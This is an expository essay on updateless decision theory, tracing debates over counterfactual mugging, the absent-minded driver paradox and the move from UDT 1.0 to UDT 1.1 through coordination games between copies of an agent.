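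The argument from binding therefore supports paying in fewer cases than UDT 1.0 does. It supports paying when the agent could have bound herself early enough to influence the prediction, or when she already accepts that her output determines a prediction made in the past. A UDT 1.0 agent pays no matter when the prediction was made, as long as her prior gives heads enough weight.

An agent who updates could also pay. If Omega predicts by running a full simulation, an agent who sees tails can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. If she is, the coin really landed heads, and her answer decides whether the real agent gets $10,000, so she could pay because she cares about the real agent's money. But she wouldn't doubt that she was real if she knew that Omega had studied her code without running it.

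Most people on both sides agree that an agent who can commit herself before the toss should do so, but they disagree about what she should do if she hasn't. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests treating the case for paying as something like cooperation with one's past self. It presents this as a consideration from outside decision theory that leads to the same recommendations and makes them easier to accept. On this view, the agent can pay without claiming that paying is the best thing for her now.

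Another way to reconcile the two sides is to say that they answer different questions, one about the best act and the other about the best policy. *Coherent Care* attributes this view to Daniel Herrmann, finds a similar one in the philosopher William MacAskill's criticism of FDT, and argues against it. The distinction explains how both calculations can be correct, but it doesn't settle which one the agent should follow when she decides whether to hand over the $100.

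### Yudkowsky's reaction

Yudkowsky wrote in a comment on *Towards a New Decision Theory* that Dai had found the key insight behind TDT. But he thought counterfactual mugging remained unsolved, because someone who has seen the coin no longer gives each side a probability of 0.5. Dai replied that the AI does no Bayesian updating and keeps its original probabilities whatever it sees. Yudkowsky had missed that part of the post.

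On further thought, he suspected he might have to accept the idea. Paying is the reflectively consistent choice for an agent who expects to face counterfactual muggings, and Dai had described a simple algorithm that pays. Dai credited Nesov with the solution. Gary Drescher commented that his book *Good and Real* had also argued for using the original probabilities, in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent should give up the $1,000 even though the large box is empty.

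Yudkowsky was startled by how an agent like this would reason about copies of herself. Suppose that after tails there is one copy of her, in a red room. After heads there is one copy in a red room and a googolplex of copies in green rooms, vastly more than there are atoms in the observable universe. She wakes up in a red room. If she thinks of herself as a randomly chosen copy, waking in a red room would be almost impossible after heads, so she should be nearly certain of tails.

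A UDT 1.0 agent acts as if tails had a probability of only 50%, because the two world programs have equal weight and each calls S once with the input "red room". Yudkowsky called this "a huge bullet to bite even by my standards". He thought it meant either rejecting such reasoning about copies altogether or accepting the self-indication assumption (SIA), a rule that weights each possible history by how many copies in it share one's observation.

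He also wanted to check whether the idea still worked if an unknown digit of pi replaced the coin. And he wanted a formal account of when an agent's decision is linked to a copy's decision in a world that her observations seem to have ruled out.

### The complaint about fixed strategies

By 2013 Yudkowsky expected the final theory to look more like TDT, extended to cover UDT's problems, than like UDT. In a LessWrong discussion that year, he accepted that UDT handles a wider class of problems than TDT, in which an agent's payoff can depend on what she would have done in situations she never meets. He placed Parfit's hitchhiker in this wider class but outside TDT's, which is hard to reconcile with his 2009 claim that TDT solved it.

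He had two complaints about UDT. One was that it divides the universe into an environment and an algorithm sealed off from it, which TDT was supposed to avoid. He had seen a version in which the universe was a function that took the agent as an input. Dai answered that none of the versions he had proposed worked like that. In the original post, S runs inside the universe, and its choice can matter even if the universe contains no exact copies of S. Another participant added that in later versions the agent knows its own source code and the universe's, but isn't told which part of the universe it is.

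Dai seems to have been right about this. Yudkowsky still saw a difference between looking for S inside a large program and drawing a graph in which some variables merely correlate with the agent's output. But he admitted that TDT, too, lacked a good general method for finding logical consequences. Dai guessed that this method was the same as the mathematical intuition.

The other complaint was that someone can blackmail a UDT agent, because she assumes the blackmailer's strategy is fixed. She doesn't take into account that he is threatening her only because he has simulated her and found that she gives in. A commenter replied that UDT seems to handle this correctly. If the blackmailer threatens only those who would pay, returning "refuse" means he never threatens her, so she refuses.

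This reply works if she recognises through her mathematical intuition that the threat depends on her output. It doesn't help against a blackmailer who commits to threatening her whatever she would do. If she treats his commitment as fixed, refusing only brings on the punishment, so she pays. But he may have committed only because he predicted that she would pay, and he might not have done so if she were an agent who refused even then. Dai's rule doesn't specify whether she should treat his commitment as fixed or as dependent on her. This is the same question of who acts first that Yudkowsky had been unable to answer for TDT.

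## The absent-minded driver, from 1997 to the updateless reading of 2009

The answer to Yudkowsky's red and green rooms problem depends on how an agent should count copies of herself. Economists had been arguing since 1997 about a much smaller case with the same difficulty, in which a forgetful driver can face the same decision twice. In September 2009 Dai brought the case to LessWrong and argued that UDT handles it more simply than the economists had.

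### The plan made in the bar

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, the economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a man sitting in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. He has to take the second exit off the highway to get home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both exits he has to spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

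Since he can't tell the exits apart, he can't plan to do different things at them. If he plans to exit, he turns off at the first one and gets 0. If he plans to continue, he ends up at the motel and gets 1. He does better by leaving it partly to chance. Suppose he continues with probability p at each exit he reaches, making a fresh random draw each time. He then gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth:

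V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The best plan is therefore to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit, which gives an expected value of 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit gives slightly less, 1.25.

Randomising rarely helps someone who has no opponent. Piccione and Rubinstein give a proof, which they credit to earlier work by Isbell, that some definite plan is always at least as good as any random one unless the agent can face the same situation twice without knowing it. For randomising to help the driver, he must also make a fresh draw at each exit. If he tossed one coin in the bar and obeyed it at both exits, he would get 0 or 1 and never reach home.

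### What he believes at an exit

When the driver reaches an exit, he can calculate his expected utility in the ordinary way and find that he should change his plan. Yet he seems to have no reason to change it, because he was certain he would reach an exit and he still wants the same things.

The conflict is easiest to see if he has no coin to flip and has planned to continue. He will pass both exits, so he thinks he is equally likely to be at either. Exiting now is worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, and continuing is worth 1, so he should exit. But if he is someone who exits, he must be at the first exit, because he would never have reached the second. He should therefore continue. Schwarz's *Absentmindedness and persistent instability* compares him to a man who learns that Death has predicted which city he will be in tomorrow. Whichever city the man settles on, he then has reason to go to the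 other.

Piccione and Rubinstein see two plausible principles in conflict here. One is that an agent who has chosen the best plan needn't reconsider it unless his information or preferences change. The other is that he should always maximise his expected payoff given what he now believes.

A driver who randomises needs a *self-locating credence*, a probability for where he currently is. Suppose he follows the best plan on 300 trips. He reaches the first exit 300 times and the second 200 times, so 300 of his 500 visits are to the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein take this long-run proportion, 3/5, as his credence that he is at the first exit. If a plan continues at each exit with probability p, the credence is 1/(1 + p). This follows SIA, because a trip on which he sees two exits gets twice the weight of a trip on which he sees one.

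### Keeping the credence at 3/5

Piccione and Rubinstein first let the driver keep this credence while he reconsiders p. If he is at the first exit, his new p will apply at both exits, and the trip is worth 4p − 3p². If he is at the second, he has only one choice left, and it is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. His expected payoff is:

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

This is largest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8. At his original p = 2/3 it is 1.6, so he wants to exit more often than he planned. Yet a driver who continues with probability 1/3 averages 1 per trip, which is no better than never exiting.

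He wouldn't stay at 1/3 either. If he uses p = 1/3, his credence in being at the first exit should be 3/4, and the same calculation then gives p = 1/2. With repetition, p converges to 4/9, the only value that the calculation returns unchanged. That plan has an expected payoff of about 1.19.

The calculation correctly assumes that whatever the driver decides now, he will also decide at the second exit if he is currently at the first. But if he is at the second exit, he got there by continuing at the first, using the same reasoning as now, and the calculation treats that earlier choice as fixed. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* attributes this to the driver ignoring logical dependence by thinking he can change his policy without changing the probability that he has already passed an exit.

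### Letting the credence change with the choice

The obvious repair is to use 1/(1 + p) as the credence for whichever p the driver is considering. The expected payoff becomes:

[1 × (4p − 3p²) + p × (4 − 3p)] / (1 + p) = (8p − 6p²) / (1 + p)

This reaches its maximum, about 1.67, at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. The driver's choice of p and his belief about which intersection he is at now depend on each other, but the answer still isn't 2/3. A driver who uses p ≈ 0.53 averages only 1.28 per trip.

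The numerator is exactly twice V(p), so it is largest at p = 2/3. Dividing by 1 + p, the average number of exits he sees on a trip, shifts the maximum. The result is an average payoff per exit, but he wants a high average payoff per trip.

Suppose he makes 900 trips with p = 2/3. He turns off at the first exit on 300 of them, gets home on 200, and reaches the motel on 400. His total payoff is 200 × 4 + 400 × 1 = 1,200, or 1.33 per trip. If we credit every exit he sees with the payoff of its trip, the trips that end at home or the motel each count twice, so the total is 2,400 over 1,500 exits, or 1.60 per exit.

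With a fair coin, he turns off at the first exit on 450 trips, gets home on 225 and reaches the motel on 225. He collects 1,125, or 1.25 per trip. If each trip's payoff is counted once for every exit he reaches, the total is 2,250 over 1,350 exits, or 1.67 per exit, so the coin looks better at an exit even though it brings in less per trip.

A trip past both exits contains two instances of the driver's decision but yields only one payoff. His credence already gives this trip double weight for that reason. The calculation then assumes that each instance determines both choices and credits each with the whole payoff, so it counts one decision twice.

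### Choosing for one exit only

The double counting disappears if the driver chooses only for the exit he is at and takes his behaviour at the other exit as given. Piccione and Rubinstein also describe this approach, and credit discussions with the game theorists Robert Aumann and Roger Myerson. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, defend it as the right way to reason at an exit and conclude that there is no paradox.

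Suppose he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit. His credence in being at the first exit is 3/5, and his options are worth:

Exit now: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

Continue now: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. If he continues with some other probability q at the other exit, the value of continuing with probability p at this one is:

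(4p − 6pq + 4q) / (1 + q)

The slope of his expected payoff in p is (4 − 6q) / (1 + q). He should continue with certainty when q is below 2/3 and exit with certainty when q is above 2/3. Only at q = 2/3 can he use the same probability at both exits without wanting to change it.

The expression 4 − 6q is also the slope of V, because the slope combines the effects of continuing slightly more often at each exit. If he becomes slightly more likely to continue at the first exit, his expected payoff rises at a rate of 4 − 3q. If he becomes slightly more likely to continue at the second, his expected payoff falls at a rate of 3q, because he loses 3 on only the fraction q of trips that get that far. The combined effect is 4 − 3q − 3q = 4 − 6q. His credences in the two exits are in the ratio 1 to q, so they weight the two effects correctly. Counting instances, as SIA does, causes no error here because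 each instance is credited only with the effect of its own act.

| How he chooses at an exit | Credence in the first exit | Recommended p | True average per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| For both exits, ignoring where he is | Not used | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| For both exits, with his credence fixed | 3/5 | 1/3 | 1.00 |
| For both exits, with his credence depending on p | 1/(1 + p) | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| For this exit only, with the other held at 2/3 | 3/5 | Any p, so 2/3 is stable | 1.33 |

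Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best plan always passes this one-exit test in any such problem. But at q = 2/3 the driver is indifferent among all values of p, so the test permits 2/3 without giving him a reason to choose it. If he has no coin to randomize with, neither exiting nor continuing passes. In other problems, an inferior plan can also pass, because improving on it would require changing both choices together.

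### Whether he controls one exit or both

Aumann and colleagues argue from two premises. The first is that when the driver is at one exit, he can determine only what he does there. In their view, controlling his action at the other exit would take magic. The second is that he must use the same reasoning at both exits, and he knows this. They hold that he can coordinate his choices only before he starts out.

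Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, call these assumptions plausible but not compulsory. Aumann and colleagues had complained of a "mysterious psychic process" linking the exits. Piccione and Rubinstein ask in return what psychic process could convince the driver that changing his action now is no evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances later. The two premises are in tension, because if he knows that he will reason the same way at both exits, it is odd for him to consider changing his action at one while holding his action at the other fixed.

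Itzhak Gilboa's reply to the original paper took the separation further by replacing the driver with two agents, each equally likely to reach the first exit, who take each other's behaviour as given. The only equilibrium in which they behave alike is the 2/3 plan. But as Piccione and Rubinstein point out, the game has another equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. They get 0 if the exiting agent comes first and 4 if he comes second, for an average of 2. No forgetful driver can achieve this average, because it requires two different outputs from one decision procedure.

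Piccione and Rubinstein also describe a test that the 2/3 plan sometimes fails. At each exit, a program computes the rational strategy, then prompts the driver to type Y to accept it or N to replace the program for the rest of the trip with one that continues with some other probability. If the program recommends 2/3 and he believes he would have typed Y at any earlier exit, he will sometimes prefer to type N. Only the plan of continuing with probability 4/9 always passes. They don't conclude that 4/9 is right, and they remark that it would fail other tests. In the original paper they called commitment to the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but they never settled on an account of how the driver should reason at the exit.

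Their test assumes that the driver has already typed Y and is choosing what to type from now on. Someone who thinks both exits share one output would say that he can't type N at the second exit after typing Y at the first, so the comparison doesn't apply.

### Bets that pay once per exit

None of this makes 3/5 the wrong credence. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) show in *The Forgetful Passenger* what such a credence is useful for. Their passenger is as forgetful as the driver but has no control over the car, which continues with probability 1/2 at each exit. Before the trip, the probability that the car passes both exits is 1/4. When he sees an exit, he raises it to 1/3, although he always knew he would see one.

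Someone offers him a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if the car passes both exits. Before the trip the ticket loses $5 on average, so he refuses. At an exit he expects it to gain him $3.33, so he buys. And he is right to buy. If he does so at every exit he sees, he has:

- a 1/2 chance of holding one losing ticket, for −$30
- a 1/4 chance of holding two losing tickets, for −$60
- a 1/4 chance of holding two winning tickets, for $200 − $60 = $140

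On average he gains $5. When the car passes both exits he collects two prizes, so here the trip should count twice. But he gets home only once, however many exits he sees. His credence is therefore correct for separate bets at each exit, but not for averaging a payoff he receives once per trip.

Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, nevertheless use bets to defend p ≈ 0.53. They divide the trip into two periods. The trip has three possible destinations, so there are six combinations of destination and current period. A driver who sees an exit can rule out the one in which he has already turned off onto the wrong road. So he learns something at an exit, even though he knew he would see one. If he thinks each period equally likely beforehand and conditions on what he has learned, his credence in being at the first exit is 1/(1 + p), and his expected payoff is (8p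 − 6p²)/(1 + p).

Their argument for updating this way is that a driver who doesn't will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose he continues with probability 2/3, so he has a 2/3 chance of avoiding the disastrous area, and suppose he still believes 2/3 when he sees an exit. A bookmaker could offer these bets:

| Bet | If he avoids the disastrous area | If he ends up there | Value to him at a 2/3 chance |
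|---|---|---|---|
| Once, before he leaves | +$19 | −$22 | +$5.33 |
| At every exit he sees | −$10 each time | +$21 | +$0.33 |
| Total | −$1 | −$1 | |

Each bet looks good to him when it is offered, but he loses $1 overall whether or not he avoids the disastrous area, because if he avoids it he has passed two exits and lost $10 twice. Milano and Perea prove that he is safe from a guaranteed loss on such bets only if his odds of avoiding the area double when he sees an exit. Here they should rise from 2:1 to 4:1, a credence of 4/5, and he would then turn down the bets on the road.

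This is a good argument for the credence but not for 0.53. Milano and Perea have the driver judge each bet on its own, because he can't control what he does at the other exit. If he also chose p one exit at a time, he would be content with 2/3. They object to holding the other exit fixed when he chooses p, since both choices come from one person with the same reasoning and abilities. But the same reason applies to the bets. A driver who decides for all exits at once sees that accepting the road bet everywhere is worth 2/3 × (−$20) + 1/3 × $21 = −$6.33, so he refuses it without needing any credence about where he is.

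Milano and Perea also accept that the driver does worse by deciding on the road. If he has to bind himself in the bar, he should choose 2/3, but if he decides on the road, he should choose 0.53, which lowers his expected payoff by about 0.06 per trip. They regard this change as a rational response to new evidence and conclude that he can't rationally commit to either plan in advance. He can foresee all of this, including the loss, before he leaves. In *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, Rabinowicz agrees that the driver's evaluation of his strategy changes once he is on the road, but argues that the danger of his abandoning it is only apparent.

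### Giving every trip the same weight

Changing the credence also avoids the double counting. In *The Absentminded Driver*, Schwarz (2008) connects the case to the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss determines whether someone wakes once or twice, with no memory of any earlier waking. Suppose the driver tosses a fair coin at each exit, turning off on heads and continuing on tails. When he sees an exit, he could be at the first with the coin about to land heads, at the first with it about to land tails, or at the second. "Thirders" give each possibility 1/3. "Halfers" give heads at the first exit 1/2, because that is its chance, and split the other half equally between the other two possibilities.

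Halfers follow the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which splits each history's weight among the instances in it. Piccione and Rubinstein had also considered this rule. A trip that reaches both exits no longer gains weight from being counted twice, so the driver's expected payoff at an exit is the average over trips, 4p − 3p². He can choose for both exits, update on seeing one, and still arrive at p = 2/3. Schwarz therefore concluded that halfers face no paradox.

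The rule has awkward consequences. Suppose a halfer will toss a coin that has a 2/3 chance of landing on "continue". If he learns that he is at the first exit, his credence that it will land on "continue" falls to 1/2, even though he hasn't tossed it yet. Piccione and Rubinstein add a problem with betting. Suppose a fair coin determines the number of visits, with one for heads and two for tails. A halfer will accept a bet that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. If he is offered the bet at every visit, he wins $1.10 in total on heads and loses $2 on tails, with equal probability.

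Halfing also leads the driver away from the best plan if he chooses for one exit only. At p = 2/3, a halfer's credence in being at the first exit is 2/3. With the other exit held fixed, exiting is then worth 1/3 × 4 = 4/3 and continuing is worth 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3, so he wants to abandon the plan. In this problem, SIA works for a driver who chooses for a single instance, and SSA for one who chooses for all of them. Later work extended this pairing to other problems.

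In *Lost memories and useless coins*, Schwarz (2015) found that combining halfing or thirding with evidential or causal decision theory gives four different solutions. He no longer treats the driver as a simple argument for halfing. In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, he favours halfing if rationality places real constraints on how beliefs change over time, and thirding if it doesn't.

### Dai's updateless reading

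UDT 1.0 needs neither rule. Suppose the agent's algorithm, S, returns a probability of continuing, and a random device does the rest. The world program then runs as follows:

1. It calls S with the input "at an exit", and S returns p. With probability 1 − p the driver turns off and gets 0.
2. Otherwise, it calls S again with the same input, and S again returns p. With probability 1 − p he turns off and gets 4. Otherwise he gets 1.

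For each p, the agent calculates the expected payoff of the whole program if S returned p on this input. This is 4p − 3p², which is highest at p = 2/3, so S returns 2/3. The calculation doesn't use the probability of being at the first exit, so S returns the same answer in the bar and at either exit, and the agent can't count its decision twice through that probability.

In the 2009 post, Dai asked why Aumann and colleagues had developed a separate theory for the exit when the driver could remember the best plan, or work it out again, and carry it out. Dai offered several guesses, including that the simple solution was too obvious to publish, that it ignored a probability that seems relevant, and that economists were thinking about people, who can't adopt a new decision theory as easily as an AI can. A reader complained that this was condescending and mistaken, since Aumann and colleagues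 had never abandoned the best plan.

The reader had a point, because Aumann and colleagues do tell the driver to choose the best plan in advance and stick to it. They differ from UDT on a driver who sets out without a plan. They say he will have some hard thinking to do when he reaches an exit, whereas a UDT agent works out at the exit what he should have planned in the bar, and does that.

UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 agree here because the driver observes the same thing at both exits, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing one output. Dai's own program, however, included a random string in the input, and S returned "exit" for a third of the possible strings. Each string makes a different input, so choosing which third to use requires coordination across inputs. This is the kind of task that led Dai to UDT 1.1.

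The case also shows little about ordinary updating. Seeing an exit rules out no history, because the driver sees at least one on every trip, whereas seeing tails in counterfactual mugging rules out the histories with heads. An agent who conditioned only on having seen an exit would still choose 2/3. The answers differ only when the agent also asks which exit this is, or when he chooses for one instance instead of choosing the output that both instances share.

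Arbital points out that the driver's two decisions are linked only by his poor memory, with no outside predictor involved. Nobody rewards or punishes him for how he thinks, so the causal decision theorist's usual complaint about Newcomb's problem doesn't apply.

UDT seemed unsatisfying to Dai as an account of knowledge, because it gives the right action without specifying what the driver should believe about where he is. Dai also couldn't tell whether TDT gets the right answer, because nobody had specified the theory precisely enough to apply it mechanically. A TDT agent would suppose the same output at both exits, so he would avoid the calculation that leads to 1/3. But he would update before choosing, and Yudkowsky had given no rule for updating on one's own location. With SSA the agent would continue with probability 2/3, and with SIA he would count the longer trips twice and continue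 with probability 0.53.

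## 2010: version 1.1 chooses a whole policy

In February 2010 Dai reported a problem in which UDT 1.0 seems to fail. The agent in this problem has instances that receive different inputs, unlike the absent-minded driver, whose instances all receive the same input.

Dai had often described UDT as finding the best complete mapping from inputs to outputs, then returning its output for the input received. But the rule he had published compares outputs for one input at a time. He had assumed that this rule would still produce the best mapping, because the agent takes into account how its instances' choices are connected.

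### Two copies with different numbers

Omega tells an agent that it has copied her and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Her number is 1. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same one.

To score the output A, a copy that runs UDT 1.0 has to work out what the other copy would do if she returned A. Write S(1) and S(2) for what the algorithm returns on each number. Dai considers both possible answers:

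- Suppose that S(1) = A implies S(2) = A. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = B. The copies match whatever she does, so both outputs are worth $0.
- Suppose instead that S(1) = A implies S(2) = B. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = A. The copies differ whatever she does, so both outputs are worth $10.

Either way she faces a tie, so she might as well return A. But the copy with the number 2 reasons the same way and also returns A, so they get nothing, even if each expected $10.

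Being unsure about each other doesn't help the copies. If each thinks the other is equally likely to choose A or B, both outputs are worth $5 and the tie remains. If each thinks the other will probably choose A, both choose B. If each tossed a coin, they would differ half the time and average $5 each, but using their numbers could guarantee $10 each.

Several readers thought the answer was obvious, since 1 goes naturally with A and 2 with B. Dai agreed that a person can find a way to win, but his question was whether an algorithm could find one just by considering the logical connections between its instances, without a trick suited to this problem. Another reader removed the trick by replacing A and B with two invented words, which Omega might list in a different order for each copy.

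Dai suspected that TDT had the same fault, but didn't understand it well enough to be sure.

### Ranking the mappings

UDT 1.1 changes the order of the work. When the agent receives an input X, she does the following:

1. She puts X aside.
2. She lists every mapping from inputs to outputs that her algorithm could implement.
3. For each mapping, she works out how her world programs would run if the algorithm implemented it, and scores the result.
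4. She picks the mapping with the highest score, using a fixed rule to break ties.
5. She looks up X in that mapping and returns the output it gives.

With two numbers and two letters, there are four mappings:

| Output for "1" | Output for "2" | Each copy receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two mappings tie. Suppose the copies break ties alphabetically, which favors A for 1 and B for 2. Both copies make the same list and apply the same rule, so both pick this mapping. Copy 1 then returns A and copy 2 returns B.

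The same alphabetical rule fails in UDT 1.0 because it breaks a tie between letters, so both copies return the same letter. In UDT 1.1, it breaks a tie between mappings, and two copies that follow the same mapping can still return different letters.

McAllister writes the new rule as:

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E)

E and U mean the same as in the formula for UDT 1.0, but the mathematical intuition M now takes a mapping f instead of an input and an output. It gives the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm implemented f, so the agent doesn't use X until she looks up her answer.

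The agent no longer has to work out what copy 2 would do if copy 1 returned A, which caused the trouble before, because each mapping specifies what both copies do. The world program then computes the payoff from those actions.

### Whether UDT 1.0 really fails

McAllister objected that nothing in UDT 1.0 forces it to fail here. The theory doesn't specify M, and with a suitable M both copies choose correctly. He counted both copies' winnings in the utility, so a history in which they differ is worth 20:

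| Input | Supposed output | History to which M gives a probability of 1 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Copy 1 returns A, copy 2 returns B | 20 |
| 1 | B | Both return B | 0 |
| 2 | A | Both return A | 0 |
| 2 | B | Copy 1 returns A, copy 2 returns B | 20 |

(His first list had an error in the third row, which he corrected in a later comment.) Copy 1 assumes that copy 2 will return B, and copy 2 assumes that copy 1 will return A. Each therefore strictly prefers the right letter, and no tie arises.

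Nesov replied that McAllister had chosen these values because they lead to the answer he already believed was correct. Anyone who can choose M separately for each problem can make the agent do anything, including the worst thing possible. M is supposed to be a general algorithm that takes in world programs and estimates how they would run, so no one should fill in its results by hand.

McAllister then tried to derive the values from three conditions that don't mention winning. First, M should leave no uncertainty about what follows from each output. Second, it should be accurate, so that the agent gets the utility she expects. Third, it should remain accurate under surgery, meaning that if someone changed the algorithm's output on one input only, the result would be what M predicts for that output.

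Only two patterns of outputs meet all three conditions, and both win. Suppose that copy 2 returns B. Surgery on copy 1's output would leave copy 2's unchanged, so for copy 1, M must assign a value of 20 to A and 0 to B. Copy 1 therefore returns A. For copy 2, M must then assign 20 to B and 0 to A, so copy 2 does return B, as supposed. If copy 2 returns A instead, the same steps lead copy 1 to return B.

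Nesov asked which of the two M would give. Nothing in the problem favours either, so he thought an honest M should be uncertain. He allowed that M might lean slightly one way, and that this could be enough to solve the problem. McAllister answered that whoever builds the agent could break the tie alphabetically, as UDT 1.1 does, though he wasn't optimistic that his conditions would work in general.

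Dai's argument is sound for any M that treats the two numbers alike, and McAllister's M succeeds because it treats them differently. McAllister's example shows that an agent using the UDT 1.0 formula can win, but gives no reason to expect that it will. The proposed tie-break gives no such reason either, because a builder who decides between "A for 1, B for 2" and "B for 1, A for 2" is choosing a whole policy for the agent.

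His doubts about the three conditions were also justified. The conditions require each copy's output to be the best reply to what the other copy actually does. Game theorists call this a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can do better by changing only her own choice. In Dai's game, the only equilibria without randomising are the two winning ones, but some other games have equilibria that are worse for every player than another possible outcome.

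### A worse outcome that no single choice can fix

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a game of this kind. An agent presses a red or a green button. Someone then erases her memory of the press, tells her it is her second turn, and asks her to press again. She gets $10 if she presses green both times, $5 if she presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. She knows these payoffs on both turns.

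Suppose that on the second turn she assigns probability r to having pressed red on the first, whichever button she presses now. Red is then worth r × $5 and green is worth (1 − r) × $10, so red is better if r is above 2/3. If she has similar expectations about the second turn when she makes her first choice, she presses red twice and gets $5. Her expectations are correct, and changing either choice alone would leave her with nothing. McAllister's conditions permit an M that produces this result.

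An agent running UDT 1.1 compares the four mappings, which are worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and presses green twice. No two mappings tie for best, so the example shows that UDT 1.1 is more than a better way to break ties.

The trap works only if she knows which turn it is. Demski and colleagues note that if both turns looked the same to her, UDT 1.0 would choose green, for the same reason that it finds the absent-minded driver's best plan.

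### Reaching an equilibrium or selecting one

In the discussion under his post *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, Vladimir Slepnev used two other button games to argue that selecting a better equilibrium isn't the purpose of UDT 1.1. In both games, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons.

In the first game, both players win $100 if both press button 1, $200 if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. This game has two equilibria, but Slepnev says that UDT 1.0 can solve it.

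In the second game, the experimenter tells each of them which button to press, and the two instructions may differ. Both win $500 if both obey, $100 if only one obeys, and nothing if neither does. This game has just one equilibrium, in which both obey, but Slepnev says solving it requires UDT 1.1.

Slepnev was thinking of agents that act on proofs instead of probabilities. An agent who runs UDT 1.0 looks for a provable statement of the form "if every instance of me that receives X does this, the utility is that". In the first game, Alice and Bob receive the same information, so Alice can prove that pressing button 2 is worth $200. In the second, if Alice hears "press 1", she can't easily prove that obeying is worth $500, because Bob may have heard "press 2", and a statement about instances that heard "press 1" doesn't cover him. UDT 1.1 looks for proofs about whole mappings, so it can prove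 that the mapping "press whichever button you are told to press" is worth $500.

On this view, UDT 1.1 makes more equilibria reachable. The other participant thought that it selects among them, since choosing the best policy for everyone is a way of choosing the best equilibrium. He doubted that UDT 1.0 reliably solves the first game, because its success there depends on assuming that Alice's and Bob's choices are correlated. He also couldn't see why the second game needs UDT 1.1, since obeying looks better for Alice unless she thinks her obeying makes Bob less likely to obey.

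He was right about the second game if the agents use probabilities. Let x be the probability that Bob obeys if Alice does, and y the probability that he obeys if she doesn't. Obeying is worth $100 + x × $400, and disobeying is worth y × $100. Disobeying is never worth more, and it is worth as much only if Alice is certain that Bob will do the opposite of what she does. So the second game distinguishes the two versions when agents need proofs, but hardly does so when they can estimate probabilities.

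Slepnev also rejected the suggestion that tie-breaking was the essence of UDT 1.1. He imagined a version of Dai's game in which both copies prefer the same one of the two winning outcomes. This removes the tie, but an agent that needs proofs still can't prove that its output leads to any particular utility.

For an agent who uses probabilities, however, removing the tie can be enough. Suppose "A for 1, B for 2" pays $12 and "B for 1, A for 2" still pays $10. If each copy thinks the other is equally likely to return either letter, copy 1 values A at $6 and B at $5, while copy 2 values B at $6 and A at $5, so they return different letters and win. Slepnev accepted that the contrast between the two versions might become less clear in this setting, and said nobody could know until someone had formalised mathematical intuition.

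Both descriptions of UDT 1.1 fit some problems. In Dai's game, two copies with the same expectations about each other reach neither equilibrium, and UDT 1.1 lets them reach one. The red and green button problem has the same structure as Slepnev's first game, except that the two instances can tell themselves apart. In the button problem, UDT 1.0 can already reach an equilibrium, but it may be the worse one, and UDT 1.1 selects the better one. Slepnev was mystified that FDT, as published, went back to comparing acts.

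### Agents who differ

Dai called the fix straightforward only when all the agents have the same source code and the same preferences. The alphabetical tie-break works because each copy knows that the other will produce the same list in the same order.

One reader showed how this fails if the agents have different source code. Suppose Omega labels the two agents with a spade and a club instead of 1 and 2. Neither agent knows how the other represents these symbols, so neither knows which the other would put first. Readers disagreed even about the usual order of the suits. This problem would not arise if the agents could read each other's code.

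Different preferences are harder to deal with. Dai later gave an example in which two agents are identical except for what they want. Each chooses C or D, and the first number in each cell is the first agent's payoff:

| | Second agent chooses C | Second agent chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| First agent chooses C | 0, 0 | 4, 5 |
| First agent chooses D | 5, 4 | 0, 0 |

Both want to reach one of the cells with a 4 and a 5, but they rank those cells differently. If each picks the pair of choices it likes best and makes its own choice from that pair, both choose D and get nothing. Dai could see no principled way for them to settle on either cell. He asked whether McAllister's approach could be extended to such games, and McAllister did not have an extension.

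Dai concluded that logical connections between agents may not be enough to produce a good and fair outcome for all of them, since they hadn't been enough even for two copies of one agent. He suggested working from the top down instead, by first specifying a fair way to merge the agents' preferences and then working out how to get the agents to join. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* still treats it as an open question how two UDT agents could predict and trust each other.

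Slepnev draws a similar boundary. He argues that if all the players in a game have the same utility function, "everyone uses UDT" is a Nash equilibrium that gives them the highest possible expected utility. A player can therefore follow UDT without knowing that the others share her code. The argument covers Dai's game and the absent-minded driver, but not the prisoner's dilemma, where the players want different things. A commenter pointed out that the argument only justifies assuming that the others use UDT. If they have already chosen something else, UDT may not be her best reply. Slepnev agreed with this way of putting it.

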